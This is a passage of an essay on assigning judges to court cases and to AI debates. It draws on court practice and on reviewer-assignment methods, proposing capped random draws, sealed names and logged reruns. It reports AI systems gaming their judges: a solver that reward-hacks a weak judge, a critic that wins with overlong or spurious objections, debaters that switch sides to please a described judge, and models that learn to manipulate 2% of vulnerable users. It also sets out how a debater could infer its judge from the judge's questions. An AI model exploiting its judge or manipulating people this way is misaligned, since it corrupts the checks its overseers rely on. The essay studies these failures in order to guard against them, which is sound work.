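If knowing the judges early makes so little difference to the briefs, though, the parties also lose little when a court withholds the names. The blog's better argument is that parties who never learned who was on the original panel can't tell when someone has changed it. A judge may fall ill or have a conflict of interest after the court has formed the panel. Under the Federal Circuit's 2022 procedures, the chief judge then names a substitute, who serves "as though originally a member of the panel". The blog suggests naming the panel before argument and noting every change since the case was assigned.

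### The D.C. Circuit's early announcements

Unlike the Federal Circuit, the D.C. Circuit used to name the panel when it set the date for argument, before the parties had filed their briefs. Harry Edwards, then its chief judge, explained in a 1998 letter that the main reason was the parties' convenience. But the judges had also realised that some parties wrongly believed they could predict a result from the panel, and might settle to avoid certain judges. "We were happy to accommodate those who might thus settle their cases," he wrote, although he didn't know whether any had.

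Jordan (2007), in *Early Panel Announcement, Settlement and Adjudication*, found some signs that announcing panels early encouraged settlement, but judged the effect "far from dramatic". He attributed this partly to how little the parties could learn from the judges' names and partly to how they responded to the names.

A simple example suggests another reason to expect a small effect. Suppose an appeal will decide whether a defendant must pay a claimant $1 million, and each side would spend another $100,000 on it. If both think the claimant has an even chance, the claimant will accept anything above $400,000 and the defendant will pay up to $600,000. If the court then announces a panel that both sides think raises the claimant's chance to 70%, the range becomes $600,000 to $800,000. It is as wide as before, so a deal is no easier to reach. If only the claimant thinks the panel is friendly,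 and puts its chance at 75%, it will want at least $650,000, but the defendant still won't pay more than $600,000, so the announcement prevents a settlement that was possible before.

A small overall change can therefore hide larger changes in opposite directions. Huang (2013), in *Trial by Preview*, faced this problem when studying a rule that makes each side reveal, shortly before trial, which witnesses and documents it expects to use. The theories Huang tested predicted opposite effects on the decision to go to trial, and two strong effects that offset each other look the same in the totals as two weak ones.

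Jordan also considered how early announcement might change which cases reach a decision. That could mislead anyone who studies judges by their votes. In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2003) used randomly assigned panels as a natural experiment to test whether the party of the president who appointed a judge predicts the judge's votes on contested subjects, and whether sitting with two colleagues appointed by presidents of the same party strengthens the effect. If parties settle whenever the panel looks predictable, the remaining decisions come mostly from unpredictable panels, and judges will seem more alike than they are.

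Naming the judges early also makes it more tempting to seek different ones. Trial Ad Notes mentions the worry that lawyers will ask for a postponement to try to get a friendlier panel. The D.C. Circuit now grants postponements only for "extraordinary cause". It also no longer names panels before briefing, though The Race to the Bottom found no official explanation for the change.

### France's ban on profiling judges

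France has tried a different way to stop people from using judges' names. A law of March 2019 generally leaves the names in court decisions published online, but it forbids anyone to reuse them to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how particular judges behave in their work. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld the ban that month. It accepted the concern that profiles of judges could lead to pressure on them or to strategies for choosing a court, so the ban is partly a measure against forum shopping. A sealed assignment hides j, the judge who will hear the case, while the French ban is meant to keep parties from working out u(a, j), how each judge responds to an argument.

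The legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen objected on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, that France had criminalised research on judges. In 2016 the lawyer Michaël Benesty had published such research, showing that some French judges rejected nearly all appeals against deportation orders while others rejected far fewer. Migrants and voters have an interest in knowing this. If the United States had a similar law, Ganglmair and colleagues could have faced prosecution for comparing Judge Albright in Waco with other judges.

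Even under the ban, a large firm that appears before the same judges every month will learn their habits from experience, while an occasional litigant depends on published analysis. The ban may therefore reduce tailoring overall but widen the gap between the two sides. A random draw that leaves no party able to pick its court would address the Council's concern about strategy more directly, without the threat of prison for statistical analysis.

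### Faceless judges

Colombia and Peru went further in the early 1990s. Because drug traffickers and guerrillas were murdering judges, they let anonymous "faceless" judges try people accused of crimes such as terrorism. In Peru the judges sat behind one-way glass and spoke through equipment that distorted their voices.

In 1997 the United Nations Human Rights Committee ruled against Peru in the case of Víctor Polay Campos, a convicted guerrilla leader. It found that a system of faceless judges guaranteed neither independence nor impartiality, since the judges might include serving members of the armed forces. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in 1999 in *Castillo Petruzzi v. Peru*, which concerned four Chileans whom a faceless military court had convicted of treason. The defendants could not find out who their judges were, so they could not assess whether those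 judges were competent to try the case. Peruvian law made this worse by not allowing the judges to withdraw for a conflict of interest.

The Human Rights Committee's 2002 ruling against Colombia is weaker authority against anonymity, because the Committee based it mainly on the lack of an oral hearing. Colombia's special courts had convicted Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela, a leader of the Cali drug cartel, in written proceedings. The Peruvian courts had other serious faults, including military judges trying civilians, but the Inter-American Court treated the judges' anonymity as a defect in itself. Peru stopped using faceless judges in 1997 and Colombia in 1999.

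This secrecy was a response to a real danger, but it also did harm. A defendant who doesn't know the judge's name can't point out that the judge is a victim's cousin or an army officer, and nobody can count how often that judge convicts.

### Publishing the name after the verdict

A court can get some of the benefits of secrecy and still be accountable if it names the judge once the case is over. The D.C. Circuit does this with motions, which a rotating panel of three judges decides, nearly always on paper. The court doesn't reveal in advance who is on the panel or when it will consider a motion, but the order normally names the judges. Lawyers therefore can't write for a particular judge, and anyone can later check how each judge ruled.

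Publishing the names afterwards also lets people question the draw. Wiggin and Dana's *How Fair Are Appellate Panel Selections* describes how a group that had defended Nevada's ban on same-sex marriage alleged, after a panel struck the ban down, that the court had chosen the judges to influence the outcome. The court refused to rehear the case. Whatever the merits of the charge, the group could not have made it without the names, and Chilton and Levy could not have tested panels for randomness. The court should also publish any substitutions, or a secret replacement would look like the original draw. If the public can check a draw by repeating the calculation, anyone can also use it to learn the judge's name early. To prevent this, the court could add a secret number to the calculation, commit to that number beforehand and reveal it with the verdict.

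Late disclosure also removes much of the reason for a ban like France's. Each published verdict adds to what litigants know about a judge, but in the invented example the party already knows all three judges perfectly and still wins only 60% of the time under a sealed draw. It can use its knowledge to find the argument that does best across the pool, but not to tailor the argument to one judge. This protection fails if the party can identify the judge during the argument. For example, a debater might recognise an AI judge from an earlier debate by its distinctive style of questioning.

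Conflicts of interest are harder to handle, because a party that doesn't learn the judge's name until it has lost can't object any earlier. Courts can catch some conflicts privately. The D.C. Circuit uses the lists of interested parties filed early in each case to identify judges who would have to step aside, usually before briefing begins. But this catches only the conflicts that somebody has thought to list. The losing side also has a strong reason to look for a conflict after the verdict, since finding one would get it a new judge. A safer rule would have both sides state their objections to any judge in the pool before the draw, and would reopen a verdict only for a serious conflict that they couldn't have known about.

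Bias takes longer to show up. If a judge rules for one side in 60% of evenly balanced cases, an observer needs about 200 verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias with a standard test. Many litigants will have lost by then. This is less of a problem with an AI judge, because its developer can test it on 200 debates, or 20,000, before it decides anything that matters.

Disclosing a judge's name late does not protect a judge who fears retaliation. A cartel can still take revenge after the verdict, and a judge who knows that the name will come out has to decide with that in mind. Late disclosure also doesn't remove milder pressures, such as a wish for promotion or a dislike of being booed. An AI judge has no family to threaten, but if debaters' developers help decide which judges get used, they can use each judge's published verdicts to choose which suppliers to reward.

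## What AI debaters do when they know their judge

Sealing a judge's name is worthwhile only if debaters would gain from knowing it. In the invented example with three judges, a party that knew the name won 80% of the time, compared with 60% under a sealed draw. Experiments with AI systems give some idea of the real gain, though most measure something slightly different.

### Picking a side to suit the judge

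Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether AI models would abandon their own view to please a judge. The models were GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. The questions had no agreed answer, and most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should stay on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

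The researchers asked each model 300 questions, five times each, and treated its most common answer to each question as its view. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. For each of these, they described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. In one case the model's answer had put duty ahead of revenge, so they described a vindictive judge drawn to vigilante justice. Finally, they asked the model to choose which side to defend before this judge.

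The models rarely argued against their own view when they knew nothing about the judge. With the description of the judge, they switched sides far more often, and overall they preferred the judge's presumed side to their own. The difference would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. It appeared both in debates and in consultancy, where a single model argues to the judge with no opponent. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

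The models' instructions were to convince the judge and win, so switching was a sensible way to follow them. The switching doesn't show that models flatter judges unprompted.

A bigger limitation is that the real judge, a smaller model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, never played the part described. Its instructions were to be objective. The experiment therefore shows what the debaters expected to work, but not what they would have gained. They may even have lost by switching, because they won more often before Haiku when they argued for their own view. (Oddly, another AI model rated their arguments against their own views as clearer and more relevant.)

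An AI debater can sometimes change sides after learning who the judge is, which a lawyer can't do. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, each debater states its own answer. If both know the judge, both may have an incentive to give the answer the judge already favours. A system trained this way could learn to repeat the judge's opinion as its own. Assigning sides beforehand prevents this, though the debaters can still tailor their arguments to the judge.

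Haiku's verdicts also suggest how much the choice of judge matters. In one format, it judged each question 24 times, with different models arguing each side. On average it chose the same answer 84.5% of the time, compared with about 58% for coin tosses. Some of the dilemmas have an answer that nearly any judge would prefer, so Haiku's own opinions don't explain all of this consistency. Still, the question and the judge usually mattered more than which models were arguing.

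### Judges who start from different beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 Americans with strong opinions about COVID-19 to judge factual claims already known to be true or false, such as that homemade cloth masks block airborne particles less well than surgical ones. Half of the participants held mainstream views, and half thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

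In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them after each round. In the consultancy sessions, one copy argued for an answer that was right half the time. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges' prior beliefs | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% before, 71.1% after | 63.4% before, 55.9% after |
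| Sceptical | 62.0% before, 69.0% after | 59.3% before, 64.3% after |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues emphasise a larger figure of 15.2 points for mainstream judges, but that is the gap between debate and consultancy, and it is large mainly because consultancy made those judges less accurate. The comparison also favours debate because they ran the debates second and picked 51 of the original judges for them, preferring those who had engaged most thoughtfully.

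The debates therefore helped people on both sides of a bitter public argument. Although the two groups were equally accurate, they could have reached different verdicts by being wrong about different claims, so the judge's group would matter to a debater defending a particular claim.

Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges to test directly whether judges are more accurate when debaters know who is judging them. They had GPT-4o play individual participants, based on details such as their age, politics, income and religion and their answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters saw this description of their judge and 77.3% when they didn't. If each figure rests on about 448 debates, as the human results do, the 1.2-point gap could easily be chance.

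This is mildly reassuring, since tailoring by both debaters didn't noticeably damage the verdicts. But it doesn't show how much either debater gained, because the two sides' gains can cancel out. An experimenter could measure one debater's gain by describing the judge to that debater alone in a random half of the debates, then comparing its win rate between the halves. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 debates in each half, which is practical with AI judges.

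The descriptions, which listed each person's attributes, may also have been poor predictors of how that person would decide. An AI judge playing a participant agreed with that person's verdict after a debate only 66% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did without a role. Two judges with the same accuracies as this pair would agree about 61% of the time if their verdicts were otherwise unrelated.

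Beliefs had much more effect on the AI judges in a 2026 experiment. Carro, Mester and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about a scientific topic, then had them judge debates on specific claims. The debates pushed Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards the belief it was told to hold. Its accuracy rose from 91% before the debates to 93% afterwards with the true belief, and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one.

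Other models responded better. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 4% to 20%, which is still very low. A judge told what to believe is an artificial case, and real biases are probably weaker. But a debater who could choose between the two versions of Claude could win with almost no argument.

Human judges did better in the same study. Among people who each read one debate and decided alone, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. The debaters never learned what any judge believed beforehand, so the study can't show what they would have gained from knowing.

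### What personal details are worth

Research on persuasion comes closer to measuring what one side gains from knowing its judge. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in short online debates on questions such as whether the United States should keep the penny. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received personal details about the participant, which an earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), lists as gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

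GPT-4 with the personal details had 81.2% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement with its side than a human opponent without them. That figure combines the effect of facing a machine with the effect of the details. Measuring the value of knowing the judge requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the details.

The published article reported this second difference as statistically significant, but it contained a calculation error. In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*, published in September, the odds are 48.7% higher with the details (95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher). The difference is no longer significant by the usual standard (P = 0.07).

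Odds are easier to compare with the earlier examples as win rates. If two outcomes start out equally likely and the odds of one are multiplied by r, its probability becomes

r / (1 + r).

For r = 1.812 this gives 64.4%, the article's headline figure for how often GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than a human, excluding ties. For r = 1.487 it gives 59.8%, so a debater who would otherwise win half the time would win about 60% with the details. The confidence interval runs from 49% to 69%, so the data fit anything from no gain to a gain about as large as in the invented example.

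A far larger study found that giving an AI personal details about people made it little more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and whether the models received information about the person. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%, while personalisation had a smaller effect. Models were also more persuasive when they gave more facts that people could check. The study had about 85 times as many participants as Salvi and colleagues' study, so its margins of error would be about a ninth as wide, other things being equal.

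The two results may not conflict, because a small effect is well within the range consistent with the corrected figures. If they do conflict, the kind of personal information used could explain the difference. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that studies disagree because they use personal information in different ways, from demographic details to people's initial preferences.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes two experiments that illustrate the difference. In one, GPT-4 wrote political messages using up to nine facts about each reader, and they worked no better on average than a good general message. In the other, GPT-4 discussed a conspiracy belief with each participant who held it, and the belief weakened by about 21%. That figure includes the effect of having a good conversation, so it doesn't isolate the value of tailoring.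 But knowing someone's actual reasons plausibly helps more than knowing their age and party.

If so, these studies probably understate what a debater gains from knowing an AI judge. A debater that has a judge's past verdicts can see which arguments that judge accepts. Brokerage firms likewise seem to have relied on arbitrators' records, which are much more informative than an arbitrator's age or education.

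The conversations may also have narrowed the difference, because a model without a participant's details could still adapt to the participant's replies. The experiments therefore measure what the details added to an ordinary conversation, which may be less than the full value of knowing the other person.

Neither study had two debaters arguing opposite sides before a separate judge. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 debated the same person it was trying to persuade. In an AI debate, the other debater can point out an argument that merely flatters the judge, or respond by tailoring its own arguments to the judge.

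GPT-4 is also an old model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. General persuasive skill works on many judges, so keeping the judge assignment secret does little to limit it. Secrecy also does little to stop debaters from exploiting weaknesses that most people share. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetoric aimed at common human biases, rather than at a known judge, moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side using it.

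### Learning the judge from its verdicts

A debater that trains repeatedly against one judge can learn that judge's weaknesses without being told its name or given a description of it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of roughly the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve hard math problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers and did not change during training. The trained model earned a reward when the judge accepted its answer, and the researchers separately checked which answers were correct.

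When the solver worked without an opponent, the judge accepted more and more of its answers while fewer of them were right. The solver had picked up habits that led this judge to accept its answers whether or not the mathematics was sound. One of these habits appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

Nobody had told the solver about Flash Lite's weaknesses, but it could learn them from enough verdicts. If one style of argument wins 60% of the time before a certain judge and another wins 50%, finding out reliably which is better takes almost 400 debates with each style. Few lawyers will argue that many cases before one judge, but an AI system can easily do so in training.

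Kenton and colleagues got better results when they also trained the same model to act as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The solver's accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak instead of falling. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had already suggested in 2024 that a judge is easier to exploit when only one side argues.

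The critic learned the judge's weaknesses too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms, which this judge tended to favour, and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of its criticisms, which also left it less room to explain subtle errors. They think debate training will usually teach debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also cite a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

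Sealing the assignment gives no protection if the debater trained against the assigned judge, because its habits already suit that judge. Training with several judges might work better, because if the debater can't tell them apart, the verdicts reward whatever works best on average, as under a sealed draw. Kenton and colleagues used versions of only one judge, so their results don't show how well the learned habits would work on another.

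An older experiment shows what can happen if the debater can tell judges apart. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained AI models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else.

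One gullible judge in a pool of 50 would be the same 2%. A developer who inspected 100 debates with randomly drawn judges would expect to see that judge twice, and about 13% of the time wouldn't see it at all. Even if the debater cheated every time it met that judge, it would look almost honest on average. The developer would have to check the debater's behaviour with each judge separately.

The users in that experiment were simulated, and they weren't judging between two sides. The later work by Kenton and colleagues confirms that training can teach a model to exploit a judge and suggests that an opponent reduces the problem. It doesn't test whether an opponent would stop a debater from singling out one weak judge among many.

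### Learning the judge from its questions

A debater can also identify its judge during the debate if the judge asks questions. Salvi and colleagues cite research showing that language models can infer personal attributes from what people write online. A judge's questions give the debater less text to work from, but they concern the subject it needs to know about.

Suppose the debater knows that each of the three invented judges is equally likely to be hearing the debate. Judge 1 asks for a source in 60% of its questions, and the other two do so in 20% of theirs. If the first question asks for a source, the chance that it came from judge 1 rises from a third to

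0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 60%.

In that example, the argument written for judge 1 beat the general one once the chance of facing judge 1 passed 40%. One question is therefore enough to make tailoring worthwhile, even though the assignment is still officially sealed. It raises the debater's expected win rate from 60% to 70%. If the second question also asks for a source, the chance of facing judge 1 rises to 82% and the expected win rate to 81%.

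This may have happened in Rahman and colleagues' comparison of announced and hidden judges. If the AI judges asked questions between rounds, as the human judges could, the debaters might have worked out some of the hidden description from those questions. That would have made the two conditions more alike and could help explain why the results were so close.

Appeals judges ask most of their questions after the briefs are filed, too late to help lawyers much in tailoring their arguments to the judges. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, the judges read a finished debate, so the debaters had no questions to learn from. But the judges also couldn't ask about claims they didn't understand.

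## Rules for assigning judges to AI debates

The courts' experience with judge shopping applies only partly to AI debate. Plaintiffs could choose their judge by filing in Waco or Amarillo, but a debater normally argues before whatever judge the developer supplies. The developer running the debate is therefore more likely than the debater to shop for a judge.

### Where the comparison with courts fails

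Because a trial happens once, nobody can observe how another judge would have decided the same case. Ganglmair and colleagues could compare Judge Albright with his fellow judges only because a court order had spread new cases among them. A developer can show one finished debate to a hundred judges and count the verdicts, which directly measures how much the outcome depends on the judge.

Developers can also copy AI judges, so one model could decide every debate a company holds. A court has to divide its cases among judges because each can hear only so many. Copying also lets a debater train against the exact judge it will face, so keeping the assignment secret protects less than it would in court unless the developer keeps the judges in the pool out of the debaters' training.

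Keeping the judge's identity secret is easier to justify in an AI debate than in a criminal trial. The rulings against Peru's faceless judges rested on the rights of the accused, and an AI debater isn't on trial. People who will rely on the verdict have a better claim to know who the judge was, for instance when a company uses debate to decide whether a new model is safe to release. But they can be told after the arguments are over.

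A litigant wants to win, whereas a developer who uses debate to check its own model wants an accurate verdict, at least while a problem is still easy to fix. The developer may prefer a favourable verdict once it has to show the result to customers or a regulator.

### The developer as shopper

A developer can shop by choosing which judges go into the pool, by rerunning a debate until it gets the verdict it wants, or by holding several debates and reporting only the best one. Developers can do any of these in good faith. For example, a researcher who tries five judges and keeps the one whose verdicts look most sensible is still shopping, because they chose the judge by its verdicts.

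Social scientists face the same temptation when they use language models to label texts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several wordings of the instructions. It used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A researcher free to choose the model and the wording could find a statistically significant difference in 94.4% of cases where none existed. When there was a real difference, the researcher could hide it in 98.1% of cases and reverse it in 68.3%. Readers would have almost no way to tell these results from honest ones.

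Those figures depend on statistical tests whose results small changes in the labels can alter, and a clear verdict in a single debate is probably harder to shift. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tests a setting closer to debate. Ten AI models marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions with the official answers available, and on average they marked 96.5% correctly. Swapping one model for another changed the mark on 4.1% of all the answers, but on 36.5% of the 47 answers that divided the judges most.

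The second figure is partly true by definition, because those 47 were the answers on which fewer than 90% of the judges agreed. But contested questions also divide judges, so a developer who can choose the judge from ten models could often get either verdict.

Judge assignment matters more when developers train on the verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to label the rewards a model learns from, so the choice of judge helps shape the model.

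### The pool and its conflicts

Theorists have studied how to run AI debates more than how to choose their judges. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), earlier theorists designed rules that constrain the debaters and specify how a human judge should evaluate their arguments. A procedure for choosing the judge therefore has to draw on other fields.

Under one possible procedure, the organizers would publish how the pool of judges is made up and screen it for conflicts of interest. They would then draw judges at random, with a cap on each judge's chance of selection, and keep the names sealed until the arguments close. They would also log every rerun, treat rephrased questions as related, and disclose the judges afterwards. The conflict check and the capped draw come from academic peer review. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering choices in advance and reporting every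 combination tried, but their advice concerns text labelling. Applying these ideas to AI debate is an inference, as are the other steps, which are based on evidence from courts.

The first rule is to publish the pool of judges, because a fair draw gives no protection if the pool is biased, as Houston's two-judge bankruptcy panel showed. The developer should finalize the pool before it knows the debate questions, and someone outside the company should approve it. Otherwise the developer has the same freedom as a chief judge who can rewrite the assignment rules by general order.

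The list has to include each judge's instructions as well as the model's name. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer. This share averaged 81% with brief instructions and 52% with long, detailed ones, although overall accuracy hardly changed. Rewording the instructions also changed 17.5% of the marks on the most divisive answers. A developer who could edit the instructions after the draw could in effect choose a new judge.

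A long list may contain less variety than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4.

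On the same test questions, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models from Google did. The errors of strong and weak models had little in common, so adding five weaker open-weight judges to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

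Human judges would probably add more variety, but the case for including them is mixed. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate corrected human judges but mostly failed to correct weaker AI models. Rahman and colleagues, however, found that AI judges playing human participants were about eight percentage points more accurate after a debate than the humans were. A pool with both kinds of judge would at least avoid relying on one of these results.

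The BellSouth case showed why the conflict check should come after the developer has settled which debaters will take part, but before the judge is drawn. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest AI conferences, has a workable model. Authors and reviewers declare their affiliations and close relationships before the conference assigns papers, and can mark a sensitive conflict so that only the organisers see it. The organisers can therefore exclude a reviewer without telling the authors who is left. The conference can reject a paper over a false declaration made to influence the assignment.

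The obvious conflict of interest for an AI judge is sharing a developer with a debater. In the exam-marking study, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was extremely lenient. Under every set of instructions, at least 96.6% of its mistakes were wrong answers it accepted. Another Gemini model had written all the answers, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured them for that reason. They had no answers from other companies' models to compare, so it may be lenient with any model's answers. Still, excluding judges made by a debater's developer has little downside if the pool is large.

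### The mathematics of a capped draw

Computer science conferences have had their own version of judge shopping. Reviewers often bid for the papers they want, and some have colluded with authors to get assigned to their papers and praise them. This is easy when a conference always picks the best match. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes simulations with data from a 2018 AI conference. In them, a reviewer who was the eighth-best match for a paper never got it without bidding but could guarantee getting it by bidding dishonestly. The hundredth-best match could get the paper this way more than a quarter of the time.

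Their remedy is to limit the probability of every pairing and then find the best assignment within that limit. Translated to debates, let S_jd be the expertise of judge j on debate d, and x_jd the probability that the judge gets that debate. Each debate needs k judges, and no judge may take more than L debates. The organiser chooses the probabilities to

maximise Σ_d Σ_j S_jd · x_jd

subject to

Σ_j x_jd = k for every debate,

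Σ_d x_jd ≤ L for every judge,

0 ≤ x_jd ≤ q for every pairing.

The last line is the probability cap, which is zero for judges with a conflict. The whole problem is a linear program, a standard type that computers solve quickly even with thousands of judges.

The cap also sets a minimum size for the pool. If n judges are eligible for a debate and none has more than a probability q of getting a seat, their probabilities add up to at most nq. They have to add up to k, so

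n ≥ k / q.

Under the 25% limit in the Fair Courts Act, one seat needs at least four eligible judges, and three seats need at least twelve. One of Jecmen and colleagues' data sets had only 24 reviewers, and each paper needed three. A 10% cap would have required 30 reviewers, so no valid assignment existed.

Conflicts of interest raise the minimum pool size further, because only eligible judges count towards it. If three of twelve judges share a developer with one of the debaters, nine are left, and the cap on each judge's chance of selection for a three-seat panel can't be below one third. With exactly k/q eligible judges, each must be selected with probability q, so the pool has to be larger than the minimum if the organiser is to favour experts.

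Next, the organiser has to turn the probabilities into assignments. Suppose two judges and two debates have a 50% chance for each pairing, and each judge can take only one debate. Separate coin tosses could give both debates to the same judge. Jecmen and colleagues' method in effect tosses one coin to decide which judge gets which debate. With more judges, the method finds a closed loop of unsettled pairings, then raises the probability of every other pairing in the loop and lowers the rest until at least one pairing is settled. It chooses at random which set to raise, with odds that keep every pairing's overall probability unchanged, and repeats the process until every pairing is settled.

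The same method can keep two judges from the same group off a panel. In the 2018 data, with reviewers divided at random into groups of 15, this rule did not reduce match quality. AI judges should probably be grouped by which models make the same mistakes, since knowing which company made each model is little help in predicting this.

### How much expertise a cap costs

With a cap of 50%, Jecmen and colleagues' assignments kept 90.8% of the best possible match quality in the 2018 data. According to *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), a study of collusion among reviewers, capped assignment lowers match quality by 5–15%.

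Later conferences reported smaller losses. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) reported on the NeurIPS blog that the conference first randomised its assignments in 2024 and kept 98% of the quality of its usual method. But its cap on the chance of a reviewer getting a particular paper was very loose, as high as 90% for some reviewers. For the AAAI conference in 2026, organisers matched 22,495 papers with a pool of 24,854 reviewers. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* that the assignments kept 97.2% of the quality in the first phase and 97.6% in the second. In the first phase, the new method also cut the number of pairs of former co-authors reviewing the same paper from 1,028 to 158.

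Match quality is only a prediction, based on bids and on how closely a paper resembles the reviewer's own work. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) examined the expertise reviewers reported after capped draws at a workshop (50% cap) and at the 2022 AAAI conference (52% cap). Randomising had hardly lowered reported expertise, so the predicted loss probably overstates the real one, although reviewers may overrate themselves.

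These figures don't measure how much expertise a 25% cap would lose in AI debates, but the loss is simpler to calculate with AI judges because copying removes the workload limit. Seats can then go to the best judges available, up to the cap. Suppose the four best judges for a one-seat debate have expertise scores of 0.92, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.80. Without a cap, the first judge gets every such debate. With a 25% cap, each of the four gets a quarter, and average expertise falls to 0.87, a loss of about 5%. If the other three judges scored only 0.60, the average would be 0.68 and the loss 26%. A cap therefore reduces expertise much more when only one judge knows the subject than when several do.

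The capped draw in this example always chooses among the same four judges, and debaters could learn to tailor their arguments to those four. A later method, from *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023), spreads the probabilities more widely. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the organiser as maximising the sum of S · f(x), where f rises more and more slowly as x grows. Adding to a judge's probability therefore counts for less when that probability is already high. If f(x) = x − x²/2 and there is a fifth judge with a score of 0.70, the five probabilities are about 25%, 25%, 24%, 19% and 7%. Average expertise falls only from 0.87 to 0.863.

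### Sealing, rerunning and disclosing

Sealing the judges' names until the arguments close limits the tailoring that most trial courts allow. Capping each judge's chance of assignment also helps. Jecmen and colleagues note that a conference can publish its matching scores and its program without revealing who reviewed a paper, because outsiders can recover only the probabilities. A 25% cap also keeps every judge's chance well below the 40% at which tailoring became worthwhile in the invented example with three judges.

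The organiser also has to keep a record of every draw and every debate. Otherwise it can run several and keep only the one it prefers, as Geoffrey Fieger did with his batch of identical complaints. Organisers can redraw for innocent reasons. For NeurIPS 2024, Xu and colleagues drew three complete assignments under each of four program settings, and the organisers chose one of the twelve by its overall statistics. Nothing suggests that they were trying to favour anyone. But under a 25% cap on each judge's chance of being assigned, an organiser free to pick among twelve draws could have a 97% chance of finding one that seats a particular judge.

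A public log should include failed and abandoned runs, and a restarted debate should keep its judge. The log matters even if the judge never changes, because AI debaters may argue somewhat differently each time. Without the log, a developer could hold the same debate twenty times before the same judge and publish only the best result.

Rewording the question can trigger a redraw, as adding a request could under the 2024 policy, and it can also influence the first draw. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* cites earlier work showing that authors could attract a particular reviewer by adding background sentences that resembled the reviewer's own papers. A developer could similarly word a question to match a judge's specialism, so someone else should write the version the organiser uses for matching.

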